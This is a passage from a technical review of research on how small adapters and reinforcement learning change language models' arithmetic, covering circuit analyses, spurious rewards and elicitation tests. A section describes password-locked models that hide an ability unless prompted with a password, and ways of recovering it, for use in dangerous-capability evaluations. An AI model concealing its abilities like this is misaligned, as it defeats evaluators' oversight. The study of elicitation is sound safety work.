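| Multiplication and division | 39.8 | 90.0 | 96.3 |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7 | 67.1 | 92.7 |
| Least common multiple | 18.8 | 86.4 | 92.8 |
| Values of a linear function | 32.0 | 84.1 | 98.6 |
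| Two steps, such as (61 − 45) × 45 | 0.9 | 59.6 | 64.7 |

Better formatting can't explain all of the gain. The base model answered 46.9% of the sums up to 100 correctly, so it must have used the right format at least that often. If it did so about equally often with larger numbers, at most about a fifth of its well-formed answers to sums up to 500 were right, compared with more than half of all its answers after training.

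The researchers used EAP-IG to find the circuit at successive points in training, keeping the top 5% of connections each time. Faithfulness was above 70% for every task before and after training. The circuit's components stayed largely the same, while the connections between them changed two to three times as fast. Most of the new components were in the middle and later layers, most of the changed connections were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. The pattern also appeared with full fine-tuning, with two other adapter methods, and in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B.

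Most of the old components stayed in use both in this study and in the work on box tracking. The two findings conflict less than the study implies by describing its result as a new circuit and contrasting it with that work. Prakash and colleagues tested whether whole heads still performed their functions but did not measure changes in the connections between them, so the connections among their 72 heads could have partly changed too.

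The gap between components and connections is also partly due to how the circuit is defined. A component drops out only when it loses all its connections. If ten components have ten connections each, training could replace half of the connections and leave every component in the circuit. Very small changes in score can also move connections near the 5% cutoff into or out of the circuit.

### Whether rewiring makes a new circuit

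In a transformer, each component adds its output to a shared stream of numbers that all later components can read, so nearly every possible connection already exists. EAP-IG measures how much one component's output matters to another on a given set of problems. This can change when the weights change, but also when only the prompt changes.

The rewired circuit therefore counts as new only if a good prompt would not cause the same rewiring in the base model. The circuit study varied the numbers and operations in its problems to check that its circuits were stable, but it did not test whether prompting has this effect.

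The two-step task is the best evidence in this study that training built something new. Before training, Pythia-1.4B got about 47% of sums up to 100 right and about 40% of multiplications and divisions. If it could have chained the two operations without losing accuracy, it would have solved about 19% of the two-step problems, but it solved 0.9%. With rank-2 adapters trained on each task separately, the same estimate is 85% and the two-step score is 59.6%. The estimate is rough because the numbers in the tasks differ somewhat, but the score rose from about a twentieth of the estimate to more than two thirds of it. Better accuracy on single operations can't explain that rise, so the adapter must also have helped the model use the result of one operation in the next.

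The researchers merged the circuits for the two single operations and compared the result with the circuit for the two-step task. The merged circuit and the two-step circuit shared 69 of their 100 strongest connections, while the circuits for the two single operations shared 51. So the combined calculation seems to draw heavily on the parts for each operation, as in the earlier example where an update carried the result of halving 48 to the components that add.

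The study also used the circuits to allocate an adapter's capacity, giving rank 32 to the five layers whose connections had changed most and rank 8 to the others. On sums up to 300, this reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when five random layers got the higher rank. The changed connections therefore seem to show where training is useful, though part of the advantage may come from the learning rate, which the researchers set separately for the chosen layers.

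These experiments used supervised training to fit adapters with over a million parameters to thousands of examples. They show what low-rank training can do to a weak model, but provide little evidence about how training 13 parameters changes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Turning up neurons that already favour the answer

To see how an adapter affects the answer, Yu and Ananiadou ran a simpler experiment. They trained 32 versions of Llama-7B, each with a LoRA adapter in only one attention layer, on 18,000 two-digit arithmetic problems. The original model scored 63.0% overall and did badly on problems with negative answers. Every adapter improved accuracy. Those in layers 1 to 9 raised it to around 90%, and the gain shrank steadily from layer 10 onwards.

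The late neurons that matter most for the answer followed the same pattern. The activity of the 50 most important neurons rose by an average of 42% with the adapter in layers 1 to 9, 29% with it in layers 10 to 16, and only 2% with it in layers 17 to 30. An adapter can improve the information that reaches the heads and neurons after it, and a late adapter has few of these left to influence.

Training amplified some of the neurons that support the answer and weakened others. On "3+5=", the adapter in layer 9 roughly doubled the activity of two neurons associated with "eight", from 8.4 to 16.1 and from 3.8 to 9.2. But the activity of the neuron that most specifically favours "8" fell from 6.2 to 3.6, and it also fell in three of the four other versions that Yu and Ananiadou examined on this sum.

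The adapter had to work through existing neurons, because it sat in an attention layer and the MLP weights were frozen. A pruning experiment gives better evidence that the particular neurons matter. Yu and Ananiadou removed 95% of the MLP neurons in layers 17 to 31, keeping those that their analysis had marked as important for one-digit arithmetic, and then trained an adapter in layer 9. The model reached 82.3%, compared with 89.3% without pruning. When they instead kept the same number of randomly chosen neurons, it reached only 17.1%. The small adapter evidently needed the neurons that pretraining had prepared for arithmetic, and could not rebuild the skill from a random set.

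### When a sharper representation is not the cause

The months task is an unusually clear example of an adapter improving a calculation. Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.3% overall. It answered every question correctly when the count stayed within the year but often failed when the count ran past December. The questions all have the same wording and kind of answer, so a faulty answer format can't explain the failures.

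Todd and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on the questions where the month number and the offset add up to 24 or less. This raised the overall score to 71.9%, or about 380 more correct answers out of 1,074. The adapter did more than memorize answers, because well over 200 of the additional correct answers were to questions outside the training range. That range contains only 210 questions, and the base model already solved at least 66 of them.

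After training, the model's activity at layer 18 fitted the ideal circles for the sum more closely. R², the share of the variation that a perfect circle would explain, rose by 0.23 on average for the decimal periods and by about 0.04 for others. An existing representation had become sharper, as the strengthening account predicts, and this seemed to explain the improvement on the task.

But when Todd and colleagues copied the trained model's circles for the two operands into the base model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying a random set of directions of the same size had as little effect, while copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain. So the sharper operand circles were not enough by themselves, and much of the gain came from something else that the adapter changed. However, they did not copy the circles for the sum, and they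 copied the operand circles at the layer where the model forms the sum, which may be too late for better operands to help. The 16 directions may also have carried the finished answer along with the improved calculation.

Todd and colleagues trained another adapter solely to bring the operand circles closer to their ideal shape, without scoring the month the model gave. It reached 73.3%. This training evidently changed other parts of the computation as well, and those changes raised the score. Researchers who find a feature stronger after fine-tuning therefore need to swap or remove it to show that it caused the gain.

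### What the rank-1 reasoning adapter responds to

Ward and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The adapter achieved between 73% and 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning, depending on the benchmark. The lowest share was on AIME24, where three more correct answers would have matched full fine-tuning, and the highest was on GPQA-Diamond.

Ward and colleagues compared the adapter's 448 detectors, including those for "Wait" and single-letter variables, with ordinary MLP neurons in the same model. As a group, the detectors responded more often to answers and solutions, problem instructions, mathematical symbols, and phrases that steer an argument. Most individual detectors mixed several meanings, so the researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the 448 detector readings as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary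 of about 2,000. A language model judged 62% of these entries to have one clear meaning, compared with 22% of the detectors. One entry responded to "Hmm", another to "is" where it means "equals" in a definition, and another to the formula for the volume of a sphere.

The list of triggers is consistent with an adapter that mainly changes how the model conducts an argument, but it doesn't show what the adapter does after a detector is triggered. The adapter would have to detect the "=" sign whether its role was to improve a calculation or to start a new line. Distinguishing these roles requires knowing how each detector then changes the model's activations, which Ward and colleagues could not establish.

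Removing parts of the adapter gives some causal evidence of which ones matter. Without its attention parts, the model scored lower but still beat the base model. Without its MLP parts, performance fell sharply, below the base model on one of the three tests. This agrees with Thinking Machines' finding that most of LoRA's benefit comes from the MLP layers. However, Ward and colleagues trained both parts together, so each may depend on the other, and the result doesn't show that the attention parts would be useless alone. The largest effects on the output came from layers 44 to 46 and layer 62, out of 64.

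### Training only the parts that help

If fine-tuning mainly strengthens an existing circuit, it should be enough to find that circuit and train nothing else. Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, tried this on GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of GSM8K problems from templates. They worked in three stages:

1. They collected a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem and looked for the token that decided the outcome. To find it, they gave the model longer and longer pieces of one solution and let it finish greedily, until one more token changed the final answer from right to wrong or the reverse.
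2. They searched for the attention components and MLP neurons whose output, when doubled, most favoured the better token over the worse one.
3. They trained only the weights of those components to prefer the better token.

One problem describes a class of 67 pupils, 38 of them girls, with 6 girls absent. After Gemma-2-9B-Instruct works out that there are 29 boys, it fails if it continues with "but no" and succeeds if it continues with "but the". The researchers read the models' wrong solutions and found mostly errors of this kind and few arithmetic mistakes.

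The table gives accuracy on new variants of the problems. The "all components" column comes from a control that used the same decisive tokens but let training change any part of the model.

| Model (instruction-tuned) | Before (%) | Selected components (%) | All components (%) | LoRA on full solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 57.9 |
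| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 79.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 74.6 |

Training only the selected components, which made up 0.17% to 1.59% of the total, raised accuracy by 4 to 11 points. Changing a small part of the model is therefore enough to produce the improvement. But training all the components worked about as well, so finding the circuit contributed little to the gains. Finding the right token seems to have mattered more, since the gains were smaller in all four models when the researchers used the first word at which two solutions differed.

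The method also doesn't keep the circuit's function fixed. It doubles outputs only to select components, and the training that follows can change their weights in any direction. A stricter version would allow only rescaling. Parameter decomposition makes this possible by splitting each weight matrix into a sum of rank-1 parts, each of which detects one input direction and writes to one output direction. Training can then adjust a single multiplier per part, which can strengthen, weaken or reverse the part's effect but can't change either direction. In a model of 67 million parameters, changing one such multiplier destroyed its ability to predict German text and left its English almost intact. Breaking an ability is much easier than improving one, so it would be more informative to test whether adjusting multipliers can improve arithmetic. If multipliers alone reproduced most of an adapter's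 gain, strengthening would be a sufficient explanation.

### A circuit for remembered answers

The existing circuit that training strengthens may recall an answer rather than calculate it. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had improved on MATH-500 after training with rewards unrelated to sound reasoning. They argue that this training switched on a shortcut that retrieves memorized answers. By their account, MLP layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval, and the layers from 21 onwards adapt the model's internal signals to it.

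Their main test resets the MLP weights in some layers to their values before training. They applied it to problems they classified as leaked, meaning the model had probably seen them in pretraining.

| MLP layers with trained weights | Leaked MATH-500 problems (%) | Leaked Minerva Math problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 78 | 50 |
| All | 98 | 88 |
| All except 18–20 | 86 | 72 |
| All except 21–22 | 92 | 78 |
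| Only 21–22 | 80 | 32 |
| Only 18–20 | – | 42 |
| Only 18–22 | – | 46 |

Layers 18 to 22 contribute to the gain but can't produce it without the other layers. Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on Minerva Math, more than resetting the next two layers did. On Minerva Math, keeping the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22 left the model slightly worse than the base model.

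It is less clear that the gain comes from memory. Yan and colleagues counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model that had learned to finish its solutions, or to calculate better, would produce the same pattern. The base model's 78% on such problems also suggests it could often solve them without training. Wu and colleagues had found almost no memorized text from Minerva Math in this model.

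Other evidence fits memorization better. On MATH-500, training made the model more certain of the correct answers but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama-3.1-8B became less certain of the correct answers and also worse at predicting the text. On LiveMathBench, which is too recent for the model to have memorized, resetting the layers made no difference.

Yan and colleagues also built a selective test. A simple classifier uses the model's activity at layer 19 to flag problems that look leaked, and the test halves the activity of 50 neurons on those problems. Of 128 MATH-500 problems that had gone from wrong to right, the classifier flagged 79, and the model then failed on 19. It flagged none of the AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench problems. This is direct evidence that the model relied on these neurons for about 15% of the newly solved problems. For the rest, the test doesn't show whether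 the model remembered the answer by another route or worked it out.

### Comparing a prompt with an adapter

Each of these studies compares the adapted model with the base model under the same prompt. Testing whether the adapter does anything a prompt could not would require comparing the adapted model with the base model under its best prompt. The test could use subtraction problems that the adapted model solves with a plain prompt, and that the base model fails with that prompt but solves after several worked examples.

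1. Find the circuit in the base model with the worked examples and in the adapted model without them. Compare their overlap with the overlap between two circuits found in the same model on different halves of the problems, which shows how much of the difference is noise.
2. Run the base model with the plain prompt and copy in the activity of one component at a time from the base model with worked examples. Note which components restore the correct answer, then repeat this with activity from the adapted model.
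3. Copy activity from the base model with worked examples into the adapted model, in place of its own, and check whether it still answers correctly.
4. Repeat the swaps with a different problem in the donor. If the donor is working on 431 − 75 and the receiving model on 226 − 68, an answer of 356 means that the copied activity contained the donor's answer. An answer of 158 means that it contained something more general, such as an instruction to subtract or a better way to do it.

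If the adapter only brings out what a prompt with worked examples can bring out, the same components should restore the answer in both cases, and activity from either case should be able to replace activity from the other. If the adapter's activity works through components that the worked examples never engage, the adapter produces the answer through a different mechanism.

A version that takes less compute compares the average change that worked examples cause in the base model's activity with the average change that the adapter causes. Researchers call the first a function vector when they take it from the attention heads that carry the task. Each change can serve as a steering vector, which is added to the base model's activity under the plain prompt. If the two vectors point in similar directions and raise accuracy equally, the adapter is mostly acting as a built-in prompt.

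No published study appears to have run this comparison for an adapter trained on arithmetic, but several have run parts of it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) examined the prompt side with a pattern task in which a model infers a rule such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. The model got 17% right with one example in the prompt and 99% with ten. Copying the activity of the relevant attention heads from a ten-example run into a one-example run raised accuracy to 88%. Copying only the activity of the last group of heads, which retrieve the answer, gave 67%, so the improvement also depended on the earlier heads that infer the rule. The extra examples evidently strengthened a circuit that was already partly active with one.

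In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) swapped the keys and values of earlier tokens between a base model and a version with a rank-32 LoRA adapter. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 12 narrow tasks each. The swap is directly relevant to prompts because a prompt can influence an answer only through its tokens' keys and values.

A base model that received the adapted model's keys and values mostly picked up its response habits, such as answering in German, refusing harmless requests, or reasoning step by step when told not to. It mostly did not pick up new skills, such as extracting records into a fixed data format or converting Georgian or Hungarian spelling into pronunciation. Those skills required the adapter to be active while the model wrote its answer. An adapted model that received the base model's keys and values usually lost the habits but kept much of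 its new skill.

If the same holds for mathematics, an adapter's gain from writing out steps could pass through the prompt's keys and values, while any improvement in calculation would need the adapter at every token. Nobody has checked this for arithmetic. The habits also depended less on the keys and values when Loos and Eberle used higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, so the result reflects how they trained the models as well as what the models learned.

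Two other studies support the idea that some fine-tuning works like a standing instruction. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model can return to its old behaviour when researchers feed it the base model's activity at one layer. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) measured the average change that fine-tuning caused in each of seven models' activity on the first few words of unrelated text. Adding a stronger version of that change to the fine-tuned model made it write text resembling its training data, even when the prompt was about something else. Part of what the models had learned was therefore a change in activity that stayed the same whatever the prompt. Such a change could plausibly make a model show its working, but it could not by itself turn 168 into 158, because each sum needs a different correction.

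Even the full test would work only on problems that the base model can solve with a known prompt, because it compares the prompted circuit with the adapter's. This may exclude most of the two-step sums for Pythia-1.4B.

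## Tests where the model's prior ability is known or controlled

Nobody has a full list of what a model such as Qwen2.5-7B can do before fine-tuning, so when training raises its score, researchers can disagree about whether training elicited an existing ability or taught a new one. Experimenters can remove this doubt by setting the starting ability themselves. They have strengthened or suppressed a behaviour before training, hidden an ability they knew a model had, and trained small models from random weights, which start with no ability to do arithmetic.

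### Abilities strengthened or suppressed in advance

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) prepared three versions of each model before reinforcement learning. The first was the unmodified base model. They fine-tuned the second, SFT+, on the target behaviour. For the third, SFT−, they reversed the objective and raised the loss on the target behaviour until the model almost never produced it.

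The simplest target was a film quotation that begins "life is like a box of chocolates". A fifth of the SFT+ training examples were this quotation, and the rest were other film lines, which kept the model from forgetting how to write anything else. Reinforcement learning then rewarded an output only if it contained the exact quotation. The table shows how often each model produced the quotation in 10,000 samples.

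| Model | SFT+ before (%) | SFT+ after (%) | Base before (%) | Base after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 | 100.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8 | 99.6 | 3.52 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0 | 98.7 | 0.48 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0 | 92.5 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The SFT− versions stayed at zero. The starting rate mattered more than model size. Qwen3-8B is the largest of the four, but its base version never produced the quotation and so never earned a reward. At Qwen2-7B's rate of 3.52%, a batch of 100 attempts contains about 3.5 successes on average. At a rate of 0.31%, about 73% of such batches contain none.

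Clay and colleagues then gave partial credit for near misses:

reward = max(0, 1 − D/n)

D is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the quotation, and n is the length of the longer text. With this reward, base Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% and base Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0%. Base Qwen3-8B and all the SFT− versions stayed at zero.

They repeated the experiment with a competition problem that asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers x and y from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The factors give 51 and 67 pairs, but both sets include (0, 0), so the answer is 117 rather than 118. For partial credit, a second language model checked each attempt for five steps of the solution, worth 0.6 in total. An answer of 118 also earned 0.6, and the right answer earned 1. The table gives the share of 128 attempts that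 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got right.

| Training | SFT+ (%) | Base (%) | SFT− (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 26.6 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Reward for the right answer only | 85.9 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Reward with partial credit | 86.7 | 92.2 | 0.0 |

Contrary to Yue and colleagues, Clay and colleagues conclude that a detailed enough reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows. But the base model had solved this problem in 5 of 128 attempts, and partial credit never produced a target whose starting rate was zero. The five steps also came from a known solution, so the reward contained information about how to solve this problem. Since training and testing used the same problem, the model may have learned the answer rather than a method.

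The SFT− model never answered 117, but with partial credit its average reward rose to about 0.6, the maximum possible without the right answer. It was probably completing nearly the whole solution, or answering 118, while its earlier training still prevented it from giving the correct final answer. A model can therefore score zero on a task even when it has almost all of the ability the task requires.

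The effect of random rewards also depended on the model's starting ability. When Clay and colleagues trained on a narrow set of 100 mathematics prompts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved, as in the earlier experiments, but an instruction-trained OLMo 3 model fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K. This drop suggests that random rewards do more than reinforce a model's usual answers, since OLMo's usual answers on GSM8K were mostly right before training.

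*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) controls all of the model's training. The experimenters trained GPT-2 models from random weights on 808,000 multiplication examples and chose what share included worked steps, while the rest gave only the answer. When a quarter of the examples with five-digit numbers included worked steps, reinforcement learning quickly raised accuracy and made the responses longer. The model had already seen both styles, so reinforcement learning evidently made it choose the longer one more often. With seven-digit numbers and worked steps in 10% of the examples, the model had not learned from the worked steps beforehand, and reinforcement learning failed with all three random seeds.

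### Abilities hidden behind a password

Researchers can also start with a model that has an ability and train it to use that ability only when the prompt contains a password. They then try to recover the ability without the password. Because they know the model has the ability, they can count recovering it with little training as elicitation.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability, even when the demonstrations covered a narrower subject than the ability did. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably. The film-quotation experiment suggests this is partly because a well-locked model may never produce a success for the reward to reinforce.

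Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with steering vectors in *The Elicitation Game*. They also built a stronger lock with circuit-breaking, training that disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability from models with either lock, while steering did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the models with the stronger lock. Combining techniques seemed to help, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators can use it.

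The code-generation result is direct evidence that fine-tuning can beat every prompt an experimenter tries and still only bring out an old ability.

However, a planted lock may be unusually easy to remove. Fine-tuning added it to a model that already had the ability, so further fine-tuning may only have to reverse that one recent change. An ordinary model that fails at arithmetic may have no such change to reverse. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* acknowledges that natural failures may differ from planted ones.

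### Addition learned from scratch

In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters from random weights on sums of numbers up to 999, and compared four formats for writing the same sums. They also fine-tuned several versions of GPT-3 on 1,000 examples in each format. Before fine-tuning, Davinci, the largest version, got 2% of the sums right, and Ada, the smallest, got none.

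| Format of the answer | Examples the small model needed for 100% | Davinci after 1,000 examples (%) | Ada after 1,000 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 128 + 367 = 495 | never reached it | 34.0 | 0.3 |
| Reversed, 128 + 367 = 594 | more than 4,000 | 80.9 | 6.3 |
| Digit sums and carries | 2,000 | 88.7 | 0.6 |
| Every step in detail | 1,000 | 99.5 | 99.8 |

Reversing the answer helps because the model can then add from the right, as people do on paper. Each new digit depends only on two digits and a carry. In the usual order, the model has to start with the leftmost digit, which can depend on every digit of both numbers. For example, 457 + 542 is 999, but 458 + 542 is 1,000.

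The number of examples needed can be small because addition has a simple structure. Lee and colleagues describe the sums of the numbers from 1 to 100 as a grid in which the entry in row i and column j is i + j. If N is the column of numbers from 1 to 100 and **1** is a column of ones, the grid is

M = N**1**ᵀ + **1**Nᵀ

The 100-by-100 addition table M is the sum of two rank-1 grids, so it has rank 2. A general rank-2 grid of this size has 10,000 entries but only 396 free numbers, and a modest sample of entries usually determines the rest. A standard method for filling in such grids and the small transformer both learned two-digit addition from about 1,500 examples. When Lee and colleagues trained the transformer on three-digit addition with the answer digits reversed, they left 500 numbers out of the training data. It still solved every test sum that involved those numbers, which the grid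 method cannot do.

These results show that a gain from a small training set is weaker evidence of elicitation when the examples spell out more of the method. A thousand detailed examples were enough to teach addition to a model with no earlier training. They also took Ada from 0% to 99.8%, so Ada's gain need not mean that it could already add. Pretraining made a clearer difference in the plain format, where Davinci reached 34% from examples that gave only the answer.

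The small transformer also learned a mapping for particular lengths rather than a procedure that works for any length. It failed on numbers longer than those in training, and it struggled with a length that Lee and colleagues had left out of the middle of the training range.

### Adapters trained on large numbers

Liu and Low (2023), in *Goat*, extended the arithmetic of a pretrained model, LLaMA-7B, by training a rank-64 adapter on its attention matrices with about a million generated problems. The adapter has about 67 million parameters, or 1% of the model. The adapted model reached 97.6% accuracy on sums of two 16-digit numbers, and 100,000 examples were enough for nearly perfect addition of eight-digit numbers. Accuracy fell gradually for numbers longer than 16 digits, the maximum length in training.

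Multiplication was much harder. When Liu and Low trained the model to give products of two four-digit numbers directly, its accuracy stayed at zero. They therefore had it write out steps:

1. Split the smaller number: 397 × 4,429 = 4,429 × (300 + 90 + 7).
2. Multiply each part: 1,328,700 + 398,610 + 31,003.
3. Add the first two terms and copy the rest: 1,727,310 + 31,003.
4. Add again: 1,758,313.

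With these steps, accuracy on four-digit products rose to 96.9%. Adding the terms one at a time mattered most, while the splitting step had little effect. For products of two-digit numbers, the model needed only one pass through the data when it used steps. It could also learn to answer directly, but that took nearly ten passes through every possible product, which is closer to memorizing a table.

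The adapter's success also depended on the base model. Liu and Low trained Bloom, OPT, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia on the same data, and all of them struggled, even with addition. Liu and Low attribute this to how the models split numbers into tokens. LLaMA represents every digit as its own token, whereas most of the others might split 74815 into 748 and 15, or less regularly.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) traces the difficulty to the middle digits of a product. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on four pairs of digits and on a carry from the columns to its right. With standard fine-tuning, the model never learned these long-range links, and its loss on the middle digits stopped falling. When the researchers changed the training to favour such links, the model reached perfect accuracy without seeing any worked steps, so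 it had enough capacity for multiplication.

*Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) found a similar gap between what weights can do and what training finds when it tested addition in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A LoRA adapter trained on 25,600 examples got 91.5% of sums right for numbers of 1 to 12 digits, 13.0% for 13 to 20 digits and none for 21 to 30 digits. An AI agent then wrote new weights directly into the model. In all ten official sessions, which also covered a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the edited model added numbers of up to 30 digits exactly, although the agent could run it only on numbers of up to 12 digits. The adapter was not the best available method for longer numbers, and its failure on them is weak evidence about what the network could be made to compute.

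Other adapters do carry over to longer problems. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) tested this on programs made of assignments such as B = A, where the model has to follow a chain of variables. An adapter in a single layer of Qwen3-8B, trained on programs of up to 20 lines, raised accuracy on 24-line programs from 15.5% to 99.0%. With an adapter trained for longer, the model solved 88% of 48-line programs. In a related experiment, an adapter trained only on code-style assignments of up to five lines raised accuracy on assignments written as English sentences from 0% to 94%.

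The study proposes that the base model stops a computation too early, which would mean that fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already has. Success on longer and differently worded problems fits that explanation, but a newly learned general procedure would also work on those problems. Adapters for at least seven other models, from the Llama, Qwen3, OLMo and Gemma families, also handled 24 lines or more. The smallest models handled far fewer, and the limit for Llama-3.2-1B was 6 lines.

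Training on correct arithmetic can even make a model less accurate. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, trained adapters for Qwen3-VL models with 30 and 235 billion parameters on about 1,000 worked multiplication problems each. Each adapter's examples used one method, such as column multiplication. Across three adapters and 144 test problems, training spoiled 113 of the smaller model's correct answers and corrected 1 wrong answer. For the larger model, it spoiled 117 and corrected 4. An adapter trained only on the style of the solutions also spoiled more answers than it corrected.

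Balter and colleagues infer that the models already choose well among methods and that training on one style disrupts that choice. But they used the training service's default learning rate, so better settings might have avoided some of the damage.

### Where low rank falls short

The arithmetic runs used adapters of ordinary size, and a larger training set can exceed what even those can learn. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B with LoRA and with full fine-tuning on two mathematical datasets, one of 395,000 questions with worked answers (about 103 million tokens) and one of 14.7 billion tokens of mathematical web pages.

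| Training data | Full fine-tuning, best GSM8K score (%) | LoRA at rank 256, best GSM8K score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with worked answers | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| Mathematical web pages | 29.3 | 20.3 |

On the worked questions, rank 64 was nearly as good, at 62.4%. On the web pages, full fine-tuning passed the adapter's best score within 4 billion tokens, and the gap kept growing.

A rough estimate of capacity explains part of this. A rank-256 adapter on all of Llama-2-7B's matrices has about 640 million parameters. At the 2 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured, it could store about 1.3 billion bits. If the model learned a tenth of a bit from each token, the worked questions would supply about 10 million bits, far below that limit, and the web pages about 1.5 billion, which is above it.

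By the same estimate, the adapter should still have had spare capacity after 4 billion tokens, when it was already behind. Slower learning probably contributed to the gap. Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues note in *LoFT* that LoRA often converges more slowly than full fine-tuning, and try to fix this by changing how the optimizer treats the adapter while keeping it low-rank.

These results fit Thinking Machines' 2025 condition that an adapter must have enough capacity for its training data. A low rank can therefore be enough for a typical fine-tuning set but too low for data that resembles pretraining data. The training method also matters. *HyperAdapt* (2025) found that rank-1 LoRA consistently did worse than standard LoRA in supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic word problems, whereas rank 1 was enough in Thinking Machines' reinforcement learning runs.

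The subject of the training data also affects the rank a model needs. When Biderman and colleagues trained on programming questions, ranks 16 and 64 reached 35.8% and 41.7% on a coding test after four passes over the data. Rank 256 reached 49.8% and matched full fine-tuning. They suggest mathematics problems in English are closer to the pretraining data than code is. If so, the rank a task needs roughly indicates how much the model has to learn, which supports the link between very small adapters and elicitation.

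Biderman and colleagues also found that the weight changes from full fine-tuning had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings. That doesn't prove the tasks required such ranks, because full fine-tuning can make many changes that have little effect on the score, and after reinforcement learning the rank-1 part of the change can reproduce most of the gain.

### New directions in the weights

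Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA changes the dominant directions of weight matrices more than one might expect if it only reused what was in the model. They applied singular value decomposition to the matrices before and after training and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They call a direction in the trained matrix an intruder dimension if its similarity to every original direction is below a chosen threshold.

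LoRA-trained versions of Llama-2-7B had intruder dimensions among the ten strongest directions of their weight matrices at ranks up to at least 256. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none, and full fine-tuning almost never produced any. LoRA and full fine-tuning can therefore reach similar scores with differently structured weights.

To test what the intruders do, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the strength of the strongest one in each matrix:

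W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)uσvᵀ

Here W₀ is the original matrix, ΔW is the change from training, and uσvᵀ is the intruder's contribution. Setting λ to 1 leaves the intruder unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes it. For a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics questions, λ = 0.3 lowered test accuracy by only 0.1% but reversed a third of the forgetting (the damage fine-tuning had done to the model's general language ability). In experiments with RoBERTa, a smaller model, the number of intruders correlated closely with forgetting but not significantly with task accuracy.

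This result is some evidence that the gains do not depend on strong new directions. The directions may still be useful, because the intruder keeps 30% of its strength at λ = 0.3 and the test changed only one intruder per matrix.

A new direction also doesn't necessarily mean a new feature. Unless a matrix is degenerate, its original singular vectors span the whole space, so an intruder is always a mixture of old directions. An intruder that mixed 4,096 of them equally would have a similarity of only 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, with each. It would look entirely new by this measure even if it only combined features the model already had. Such a combination could still be a new connection between abilities, so intruders don't rule out teaching either.

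TinyLoRA performs best with two frozen directions per matrix, and in that setting it can only rotate and rescale within the plane of those directions. Any line in that plane lies within 45 degrees of one of them, so its similarity to that direction is at least 0.7. If the threshold for counting a direction as an intruder is below 0.7, TinyLoRA cannot create one, so the gains from its 13 parameters do not depend on intruders.

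Work on features supports reuse more directly than work on weights. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* reports that LoRA consistently prioritises features that were already common in the pretraining data, while full fine-tuning prefers simple features regardless of the task. However, LoRA's preference for familiar features does not rule out learning others, and adapters such as Goat's clearly extended what their base models could do.

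### Fine-tuning in capability evaluations

Developers and regulators test models for dangerous abilities, such as finding weaknesses in software, before deciding how to release or restrict the models. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation for this purpose as a procedure that gives an upper bound on how well a model might perform. Prompting alone cannot provide that bound, because someone else may find a better prompt or train an adapter.

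If training a dozen parameters or using a few demonstrations can bring out an ability, anyone with the model's weights can do so easily, so evaluators should count it among the model's abilities. The password experiments give evaluators a second reason to fine-tune. A model may score low because earlier training suppressed an ability, and prompting may not reveal this.

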